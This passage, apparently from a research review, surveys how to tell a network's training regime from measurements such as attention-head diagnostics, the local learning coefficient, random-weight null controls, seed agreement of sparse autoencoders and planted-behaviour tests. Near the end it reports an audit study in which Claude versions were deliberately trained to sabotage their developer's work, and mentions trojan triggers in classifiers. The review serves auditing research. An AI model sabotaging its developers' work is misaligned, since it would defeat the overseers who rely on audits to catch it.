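Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument of Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers should study training as well as finished models. They note that most circuit analyses cover one model and often one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit would appear with another random seed or at another stage of training. They also give a real example of the leftover structures that Saphra warned about. Neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class seemed a promising basis for interpretation, but later studies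 found that they harm performance and date from early training.

Biderman and colleagues set three goals, each harder than the last: predict a property of the finished model, intervene when a run is going wrong, and design training to produce desired properties. Developers can already predict loss from model size and computing power. Some safety researchers object that deployed models need fixes now, before any such theory exists. Biderman and colleagues accept short-term fixes but think the same failures will recur until someone understands their causes. Achieving the first goal alone would help an auditor if the predicted property were an interpretability tool's success rate.

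### Two measures of attention heads

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) analysed 1,120 training runs of small transformers on modular arithmetic to find easily computed quantities that track the regime during training. Verma proposes two diagnostics, both of which compare attention heads. A layer has several heads, each with its own table of weights for how much each position in the input draws on the others.

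The first diagnostic is the average similarity between heads. Write the attention weights of head *i* over a batch of inputs as one long list *A*ᵢ. Then

*s* = the mean of cos(*A*ᵢ, *A*ⱼ) over all pairs of heads in a layer, averaged over layers.

The second diagnostic measures how much the heads differ in focus. If a head gives the positions weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, its entropy is −Σ *a*ₖ log *a*ₖ. The entropy is 0 for a head that attends to only one position and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for a head that divides its attention equally among three. The diagnostic, σ_H, is the standard deviation of the entropies across the heads in a layer, again averaged over layers.

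Suppose one head attends only to the first of three positions and another attends to all three equally. Their similarity is 0.58 and σ_H is 0.55. If the second head attends only to the second position instead, both values drop to 0. σ_H is 0 because the two heads are equally focused. Each diagnostic therefore misses some differences that the other catches. The network computes the attention weights anyway, so measuring both diagnostics every ten steps adds about 3% to training time.

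In a typical run, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking. It then fell to about 0.88 as the heads developed different patterns, while test accuracy stayed high. Some networks stopped generalizing when Verma continued training to 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In one, the similarity returned to about 0.99 as test accuracy fell to 46%. A reading of 0.99 can therefore occur when generalization is beginning or when it has broken down, and an auditor would need the accuracy log to tell which.

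Verma also tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict whether a network would keep generalizing. The better of two classifiers, trained on 998 runs, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on 50 new runs with weight decays that were not in its training data. This fell short of the 0.85 standard set in advance, so Verma describes the diagnostics as "correlational only". Weight decay and the total size of the weights each contributed more to the classifier than either head diagnostic did.

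An intervention also suggests that generalization does not depend on what σ_H measures. When Verma reset two of the eight heads partway through training, σ_H later peaked at a lower value, but every network still generalized.

### The map of weight decay and model size

For addition modulo 97, Verma trained 210 transformers with 0.82 million parameters at 13 values of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
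|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Almost no networks generalize |
| 0.1 to 2 | About 90 to 100% generalize, after 1,090 epochs at 0.1 and 83 at 2 |
| 10 | All heads collapse to the same attention pattern |

The fitted threshold is 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.020. At a weight decay of 1, the small networks generalized reliably, but a network with 85 million parameters collapsed by epoch 3,000, with a head similarity of 1.000 and a σ_H of zero. All sizes used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for the largest network.

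Verma declines to infer a scaling law from these results. The three-size comparison used only three values of weight decay. A comparison of the small model with a 19-million-parameter model tested more values and gave thresholds of 0.0077 and 0.0128, but their confidence intervals overlap.

An auditor who knew only the training settings would have trouble using this map, because the threshold varied between experiments. For the small transformer, it was 0.0158 in one set of runs and 0.0077 in another that pooled four arithmetic operations. It was 0.051 for a feedforward network and 0.037 for a recurrent network. In Kataria's sweep of feedforward networks, the reported border was near 1, about 20 times higher than in Verma's.

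Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The pooled runs lasted 10,000 epochs, or about 92,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.001. At a weight decay of 0.0077, decay alone would shrink a weight to about half its size over the run. With less decay, the memorized solution may not have had time to fade. A similar calculation by Verma, fitted to how quickly the weights shrank in one run, gives a threshold of 0.0124. For two of five seeds, the same calculation gives a value outside the measured interval.

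The diagnostics require attention weights from the training run or several checkpoints, and they don't apply to networks without attention heads. Verma validated them only on modular arithmetic and did not test whether any interpretability tool works better in one regime than another.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient does not require attention heads. It measures how many ways there are to change a network's weights slightly without raising the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume *V*(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

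*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the coefficient, and has nothing to do with weight decay.

With two weights and the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. With the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, changing either weight alone from zero leaves the loss at zero, and λ is only 1/4. Making ε ten times smaller shrinks the region tenfold in the first case but only about 1.8-fold in the second. A loss that curves upwards in all *d* directions has λ = *d*/2. A lower λ means the minimum is more degenerate, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

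Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. The sampler starts at the trained weights *w*\* and takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a force of strength γ pulls it back towards *w*\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (*n*/log *n*) × (average loss of the samples − loss at *w*\*),

where *n* is the number of training examples. If *n* is 1,000 and the samples have an average loss 0.05 higher than the trained network, the estimate is about 7.2.

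The coefficient estimates were accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true values. For ordinary networks the true values are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only networks that differ in a single respect. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lowered the coefficient, even when the training loss had reached zero. The coefficient can therefore differ between hyperparameter settings that give the same training loss.

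The sampler has its own settings, which *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune for numerical stability. The step size differed sixfold between two experiments. An auditor needs the weights, a sample of the training data and enough computing power to run the network many times. One checkpoint is enough for an estimate, but interpreting the estimate usually requires comparing it with those from other checkpoints or similar networks.

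### Pentagons, hexagons and two kinds of transition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applied the coefficient to Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with six features in two dimensions and exactly one feature active at a time. The feature directions tend to form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the features, and a hexagon represents all six.

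The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 compared with 0.069) but a higher coefficient (8.5 compared with 7). The pentagon leaves three parameters free: the two coordinates of the missing direction and its bias. The hexagon fixes all three, and each fixed parameter adds one half to the coefficient.

The coefficient does not always separate these cases, so an auditor cannot rely on it alone to tell that a feature is missing and that no tool could find it in the activations. Chen and colleagues also describe a pentagon with a positive bias for the missing feature, and its coefficient is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. An auditor would need the loss, which is 0.062 for this pentagon, to tell the two apart.

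The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models like neural networks. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. With *n* examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the lowest loss in that region. The first term grows faster with *n*, so the learner prefers simple solutions when data are scarce and accurate ones when data are plentiful. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 2 higher than another, preference switches where *n*/log *n* = 2/0.01 = 200, at about 1,460 examples. Chen and colleagues call such a switch a Bayesian transition. For the toy model, theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples, and sampling showed one between 600 and 700.

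A dynamical transition happens within one training run, when the network leaves a plateau near one solution and moves quickly to another. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the estimated coefficient rose as the loss dropped. They propose that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian one. The reverse does not hold, since they never saw ordinary training move from pentagon to hexagon. A barrier of high loss between the two may explain this. Their proposal remains unproven in the toy model, where the analysis was inconclusive for two of the observed transitions.

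Regimes that depend on weight decay or width are differences between finished networks, so neither kind of transition is quite what an auditor needs to detect. Chen and colleagues mention that the Bayesian solution can also jump when a hyperparameter changes, but they do not examine this case.

### Stages in transformers and reinforcement learning

Researchers have used the coefficient to divide the training of larger models into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked it in a language model with about 3 million parameters and placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then built the two parts of the induction circuit one after the other. Most stages matched a change that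 the researchers could identify independently, and other random seeds gave similar divisions.

The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by using a strong enough pull γ, but these estimates may not measure the quantity the theory defines.

The direction of change also varies. In *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, the coefficient fell as attention heads specialized. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact values for networks with quadratic activations and finds that the coefficient tracks the start of generalization. An auditor should therefore not use the direction of change alone to judge whether a network has gained or lost structure.

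*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one series of episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than elsewhere. During training, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and ate the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The coefficient rose rapidly at each change of behaviour.

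During the final stage, the coefficient gradually fell in every run although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The network was still reorganizing in some way that a log of rewards would not have shown. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between their Bayesian theory and the training method used in practice is an open problem.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculate the local learning coefficient for one component at a time. This showed how attention heads specialize during training and led them to a previously unidentified circuit for multi-token patterns. They used the coefficient as an interpretability tool, but their result does not show when other tools will work.

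The second line of evidence uses susceptibilities, which measure how a component's coefficient responds when one kind of input becomes slightly more common. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for the mouse and checks them with activation steering. On average, the mouse was harder to steer away from directions identified using the susceptibilities. This links a loss-based measure to the effect of a tool, though only for one small agent. The finished networks also retained traces of when they had passed through earlier stages.

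For SAEs, the nearest equivalent is *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, an exploratory forum post that adapts the local learning coefficient to single directions in the activations. The researchers were not sure beforehand whether SAE features or random directions should score higher. Even a reliable difference would only help to judge an SAE's atoms after training, not predict whether the SAE will recover the true features.

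### A sparsity sweep without a transition

In 2026, a critic tested whether the coefficient tracks the formation of structure, again using the toy model with two dimensions. The critic looked for a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the 20 random seeds produced a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the coefficient was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments. Chen and colleagues may have seen clean transitions more often because they started many of their runs near a square arrangement, which they chose to make transitions easier to observe.

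The critic then varied the sparsity of the inputs. When each feature was zero only 30% of the time, the network kept two features and had no transition, so a measure of structure formation should have stayed fairly steady. Instead, the coefficient drifted about three times as much as it did at 70% sparsity, the setting used to study the jump. It also did not register the first features, which appeared much earlier than the jump in rank.

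Supporters of the coefficient could reply that the theory predicts a rise at certain transitions but does not require the coefficient to stay constant otherwise. Elliott and colleagues had themselves reported a steady fall without a change in behaviour. Changing the sparsity also changes the data and the loss, so the comparison is less controlled than those Lau and colleagues recommend.

The estimator itself could account for some of the drift. For a single weight with the loss *hw*²/2, it gives on average

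½ × *Nh*/(*Nh* + γ), where *N* = *n*/log *n*.

The true coefficient is ½ for any positive curvature *h*, but the estimate approaches ½ only when *Nh* is much larger than γ. If *Nh* rises from γ to 9γ during training, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.45 with no change in degeneracy. Denser inputs activate each feature more often and probably increase the curvature. Repeating the sweep with several values of γ would show how much of the drift comes from this effect.

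These replies defend the theory more than they help an auditor. If the coefficient can change substantially without a transition, a change in it is weak evidence of one. The change is more useful as confirmation when a second measure, such as effective rank, changes at the same time. Verma compared effective rank with σ_H at 11 checkpoints of one run and found a correlation of 0.46, but the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.82, so the two may be unrelated.

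### How far the representation has moved

Lazy training leaves a network's features close to their random starting point, so an auditor might try to detect it by measuring how far the network has moved. The simplest measure is

‖*W*ₜ − *W*₀‖ / ‖*W*₀‖,

the size of the change in the weights relative to their initial size. It requires the initial weights as well as a later checkpoint. A value of 0.01 would suggest lazy training, but a large value says little about what the network has learned.

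Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that a split into lazy and rich is too coarse. They treat the activations for each class of images as a cloud of points and calculate a capacity, which is roughly the number of classes that a linear classifier can separate per dimension. It is approximately

(1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*,

where *R* is the radius of a typical cloud relative to its distance from the origin and *D* is the number of dimensions in which it varies. This requires labelled inputs and the activations at a checkpoint, but not the initial weights.

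A network can raise its capacity by reducing either the radius *R* of its clouds or their dimension *D*. With *R* = 1 and *D* = 10, the capacity is 0.2, and either halving *R* or reducing *D* to 4 raises it to 0.5. Chou and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks ended with about the same capacity despite having different kinds of initial weights, but some had clouds with a larger radius and fewer dimensions, and others had the reverse. Some networks had changed more only because their initial features were less useful.

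In the experiment most relevant to interpretability tools, Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and adjusted the scale of the output to make training lazier or richer. They then trained linear probes on the last layer to recognise the 100 classes of a different dataset, CIFAR-100. As training became richer, probe accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on the original ten classes kept improving.

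A probe can therefore perform much worse as a training setting changes, even while the network gets better at its task. A measure that only separated lazy from rich would not have shown this, because the probe worked well in one part of the rich regime and poorly in another. The richest networks may have discarded information that was not needed to separate the ten original classes, so the poor results do not necessarily reflect a flaw in the probe.

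Capacity on CIFAR-100 correlated strongly with the probe's accuracy, but this is a weak form of prediction. Both measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the same labelled classes, so an auditor with the data to calculate the capacity could train the probe instead. Predicting the probe's failure from the original ten classes alone would be more useful. Chou and colleagues suggest this as a possible application and leave it to future work.

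### Synergy between neurons

Some information-theoretic measures require neither labels nor a known algorithm. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measures synergy, the information that neurons carry together but not separately. For example, if two coins are tossed independently, you can tell whether they match only by seeing both results. Redundancy, by contrast, is information that several neurons each carry.

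Clauw and colleagues trained a feedforward network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using five random seeds for each setting. At weight decays of 0.1 and 2, synergy peaked early and the networks later grokked. At 10 and 50, synergy was lower and the networks never generalized. The peak is a promising early sign of grokking, but four values of weight decay are too few to establish a rule, and Clauw and colleagues call for statistical tests on more models. They tested whether synergy predicts generalization but did not test whether it predicts how well an interpretability tool works.

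The method needs activations from checkpoints early in training, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the size of the network. Clauw and colleagues merged the 250 neurons into ten groups and searched all 1,013 combinations of two or more groups. Twenty groups would give more than a million combinations, so applying the method to a language model would require either very coarse groups or a search that skips most combinations.

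## Tests of the regime on a finished model

Detecting synergy and most other signs of the regime requires checkpoints or logs from training. An auditor who has only the final weights can still run a tool on a scrambled copy of the model, retrain the tool from a new starting point, or add something known to the model and check whether the tool finds it. Researchers designed these experiments to check whether a tool's results can be trusted. No one seems to have published an attempt to identify a training regime with them, so using them for that purpose rests on inference.

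### Running the tool on random weights

If a tool gives similar results on a trained network and on one with random weights, the results are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

An early use of this null control was to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The simplest map is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the score *S* for a class would change if each pixel of the image *x* changed slightly. Guided backpropagation changes this calculation by setting negative values to zero at each ReLU. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The gradient maps changed, but the guided maps stayed the same however many layers were random. The guided maps also looked much like the output of an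 edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only memorize the labels, so comparing them with normally trained networks is close to comparing two training regimes. The gradient maps differed substantially between the two. The guided maps also changed, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a person could have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

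A tool's result on this test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both kinds of map highlighted the correct object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. If an image contains only one object, a map that follows the object may look the same for every network, so a tool can fail this test because the images are too simple.

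### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to SAEs, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input every time.

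Each tested layer had its own top-*k* SAE, with *k* = 32, trained on 100 million tokens. A language model described 100 randomly chosen atoms from each SAE, then used each description to judge which marked tokens had activated the atom. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

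One possible reason is that random layers preserve structure already present in text. Suppose a token's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of properties and the columns of *D* are their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

This is still a sparse combination of directions, now the columns of *WD*, so an SAE could find them even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that this is plausible. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

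A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each atom's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers. In the random models, most atoms responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. One atom, for example, responded to the word "trainers".

Lazy training leaves activations close to those of a random network, but description scores can't be used to detect it, because fully trained models also scored like random ones. The spread over tokens is more promising, but Heap and colleagues tested it only on random and fully trained models. They also stress that their results do not rule out SAEs learning something extra from trained models.

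### Testing against a stated alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the null control into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, so a researcher should state which alternative the evidence rules out and how uncertain the estimate is.

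To test a finding, the researcher applies the same method to *B* randomized versions of the network and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of randomized versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

If the real network beats all 20 randomized versions, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 versions, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.0099.

The paper reports this test for probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized BERTs at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomized versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

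In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers clearly outperformed the random ones, which suggests that training added some spatial information.

Testing every layer brings back the salmon problem. If each of 12 layers has a 5% chance of passing by accident and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 corrects for this, but the test then needs at least 239 randomized networks to reach the new threshold.

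Comparing the model with a random network can test whether it has learned anything, but not whether it has memorized or generalized. A memorizing network of the same architecture is the natural comparison for that second question. The paper suggests partially trained checkpoints as one kind of null, but an auditor with only the final weights would have to train the comparison networks.

Even with a good null, researchers can't tell which of two explanations is right if both fit. In the paper's example, two components *A* and *B* each copy an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting *B* to zero leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that *A* is the whole circuit, but setting *A* to zero suggests the same of *B*. Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 is a better test, because the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only *B* cannot explain. In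 this example the researcher knows which intervention will separate the explanations, but how to find one in a large network is an open problem.

### Randomizing the tool

The researcher can also leave the model unchanged and randomize the SAE's atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that this tests a different source of apparent success than randomizing the model's weights does. It checks whether a result depends on what the SAE learned rather than on what the model learned.

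Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a Gemma model with either the atoms or the encoder weights fixed at random values. In a third version, each atom could move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when single atoms were used as probes. The researchers suspect that normal SAEs may train lazily, reducing their loss with small adjustments to random atoms. If so, an auditor has the SAE's training regime to consider as well as the model's.

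A finding can still be real if it persists when random directions replace the trained dictionary. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that the effect of fine-tuning on a model's activations remained detectable after this replacement. The detection was sound, but it was not evidence that the dictionary's atoms were meaningful.

### Training the tool again

Another check is to train the SAE several times from different random seeds and see which atoms recur. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose making this a standard test. Their measure pairs each atom *a*ᵢ in one dictionary with a different atom *b*ᵢ in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average

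(1/*n*) Σᵢ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)|.

Agreement reached about 0.80 for top-*k* SAEs on Pythia-160m. It ranged from 0.51 for the group of atoms that fired least often to 0.96 for the group that fired most often, so an auditor looking for a rare hidden behaviour would be relying on the least reproducible atoms.

The 0.80 figure is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise agreement. They found that top-*k* SAEs were among the most consistent, but an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found that top-*k* SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

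The score should also be compared with that of random directions. In a synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, the atoms of top-*k* SAEs matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would also score about 0.6, because directions can't differ much in 8 dimensions. In Pythia-160m, with 768 dimensions and 16,384 atoms, random dictionaries would score below 0.2.

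SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree even when they find the true features. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 atoms for 80 true features, the match with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between seeds was only 0.77. Each feature had several good candidate atoms, and different runs ended up with different ones.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which atoms would recur in others, because training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three values of *k*. They counted an atom as stable if the other two SAEs with the same *k* each had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

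Lim and colleagues' best single predictor of an atom's stability was crowding, the average cosine between the atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the atom fires. Six statistics together reached 0.869. Crowded atoms recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They suggest that crowded regions contain concepts that every run has to represent, while isolated atoms may result from chance differences in the starting weights. Matched atoms also fired on the same tokens, so the result does not just reflect the many similar directions available in a crowded region.

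The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. All their runs used the training data in the same order, which probably made agreement easier.

The largest change in stability came from the tool's settings. About 64% of atoms were stable at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but only 3% at *k* = 256. Most atoms at *k* = 256 never fired, but even among those that fired, only about 16% were stable. An auditor who used *k* = 256 might have concluded that the model had no consistent features, although a lower *k* would have found many. Three values of *k* are too few to tell whether the drop is abrupt.

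High agreement between seeds can also be misleading, because every seed can make the same mistake. Feature absorption, for example, makes an SAE's code sparser, so it is likely to appear in many runs. SAEs trained on a random transformer might also agree, since the same words appear in the data each time. Training SAEs from several seeds on a randomized copy of the model would show how much agreement comes from the text alone.

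### Planting a known answer

A tool can miss a feature or behaviour that is present in the model. To measure how often this happens, a researcher can plant a known one and see whether the tool finds it. *SteerCheck* (2026), which examines audits based on steering, treats a negative result as uninterpretable until such a positive control has shown that the test can be passed. Three of its four test cases passed, but none of these passes held under a stricter sensitivity analysis.

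Positive controls can reveal that a test is too weak. One part of the audit in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* could detect only differences of about 0.081 or more in an overlap score. Fine-tuning was known to change the score by 0.025, so that part of the audit would have missed the change.

A badly designed control can also make a sound tool look broken. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), a control classifier meant to respond mainly to a blue-whitish veil on the skin responded about four times as strongly to edits of blood vessels or pigmentation. The researchers traced the problem to the control's design. For four other concepts, they built new controls from pairs of images matched on the remaining features, and all 16 passed.

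Anthropic tested a whole audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor who reviewed the results identified all five models correctly within two hours.

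The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when combining thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues tested behaviour rather than an interpretability tool, and their saboteurs did not try to hide. Still, the experiment showed at which step the audit lost the evidence, which a test on unaltered models could not have done.

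### Why planted and natural items differ

A tool that finds a planted item may still miss a natural one. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) scored tools on how well they helped people identify trojans, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. In the earlier benchmark behind the competition, people chose the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. The organizers call such a benchmark a basic sanity check, because real faults may not resemble trojans.

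Planted behaviours in language models may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues found readable traces of the training data across 33 model organisms. An AI agent that used these traces was more than 30 times as successful at identifying specific details of the training as agents that could only question the models. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool's success on such models carries over to natural behaviours, because the result also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour.

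Fine-tuning also changes the model under audit. A behaviour planted at the end of training may sit on top of the existing representation, whereas a natural behaviour developed along with that representation. If so, auditing for the planted behaviour mostly tests how the tool performs in the regime of the fine-tuning.

An auditor could avoid this by adding a random direction to the model's recorded activations on selected tokens, then training an SAE on the altered recordings. The model stays the same, and the auditor can use one SAE to test many planted directions with different strengths and frequencies. Even if the SAE finds all of ten similar directions, the result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Natural features may also be harder to find than random directions, because they tend to occur together.

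### A procedure in order of cost

An auditor could begin with the cheapest test and continue only as far as the question requires:

| Step | If the result is good | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a probe with probes on at least 20 randomized copies | Training added information that the probe can read, so very lazy training is less likely | Training may have been lazy, or the information was already in the input |
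| Use crowding and similar statistics to predict which atoms will recur | The SAE probably has many reproducible atoms | The SAE's settings may be wrong, so no conclusion about the regime |
| Plant directions in recorded activations and train one SAE | If an expected natural feature is still missing, the model may not represent it | A missing natural feature may be present but hidden from the SAE |
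| Train SAEs with several seeds and values of *k*, on the model and on a randomized copy | Higher agreement on the model suggests consistent learned structure | A drop at only some values of *k* points to the tool; low agreement everywhere leaves the cause open |
| Fine-tune copies with planted behaviours, alongside harmless copies | The audit can find behaviours of that kind and strength | A failed search for a natural behaviour is weak evidence that none exists |

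The third step could help distinguish the two phases in Guo and colleagues' toy model: partial representation, in which rare features are missing, and full representation. If an SAE finds planted directions as rare and weak as the expected feature but doesn't find the feature, partial representation becomes more likely. If it misses the planted directions too, the test can't distinguish the phases.

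None of the five steps has been validated as a test of the regime. Evidence supports using the null control for probes, agreement between seeds and planted behaviours for their original purposes. The crowding statistics have been tested on only two families of ordinary trained models, and most evidence on planted features comes from fully synthetic activations. Researchers could validate the procedure on toy models from both sides of the critical width, or on a mix of modular-addition networks that memorized and ones that generalized. An auditor would run the steps and try to sort the networks without being told which was which.

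## Whether the changes are abrupt

Sorting networks into regimes is easiest when the regimes have clear borders. If one kind of network shades gradually into another, an auditor has to estimate how far along the range a model lies. The six cases examined so far differ in how sharp their borders are and in how well researchers have tested them:

| Case | Setting varied | Quantity measured | What changed | How sharp | Sharpness tested against system size? |
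|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | Width | Fraction of features represented | Model | Continuous, with a corner at the critical width | No |
| SAEs on planted features | Sparsity penalty, nesting, dictionary size | Features recovered | Tool | No threshold found, because full recovery never occurred | No |
| Grokking | Share of the table used for training; weight decay | Concentration of the activations; share of runs that generalize | Model | Steep in both | Yes for the training share; too little data for weight decay |
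| Clock and pizza | Attention rate | Gradient symmetricity, distance irrelevance | Model | Gradual | No, although width moved the border |
| Vision transformers | Weight decay | Variety of SAE atoms in use | Model, tool or both | Reported as a sharp threshold near 0.01 | None reported |
| Language models with planted behaviours | Training method | Success of oracles, steering and lenses | Model | Large differences, but no ordered setting and so no threshold | No |

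### Finite-size scaling

To tell a phase transition from a crossover, physicists repeat the sweep at several sizes and compare the curves, a method called finite-size scaling. In this invented example, a researcher measures how often a tool succeeds at five values of a training setting, in networks of three widths:

| Width | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
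| 400 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The curves cross at 0.50 and get steeper. If we extend them beyond the table, the range over which success climbs from 10% to 90% is 0.44 wide at the smallest width, then 0.22, then 0.11. It halves whenever the width quadruples, so it shrinks as one over the square root of the width *N*. This suggests plotting success against

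*u* = (*x* − 0.50)√*N*,

where *x* is the setting. A success rate of 73% then falls at *u* = 1 for every width, since *x* is 0.60, 0.55 and 0.525 respectively. All three curves collapse onto one. In an infinitely wide network, success would jump from 0 to 100% at 0.50. If every row had looked like the first, the change would be a crossover.

A collapse is weaker evidence when the sizes are close together. The researcher chooses the critical value and the power of *N* that make the curves line up, and over a narrow range of sizes many choices work about equally well.

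Some transitions would show up as a sharper corner instead of a steeper slope. In the toy model of superposition, the predicted fraction of represented features rises in proportion to the width until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Guo and colleagues trained models with up to 65,536 features, but they compared sizes using a variant that forces all feature directions to have the same length. This variant can't drop individual features, so it has no transition. The comparison supports their formula for the loss but does not show whether the corner sharpens.

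### Which cases have been tested

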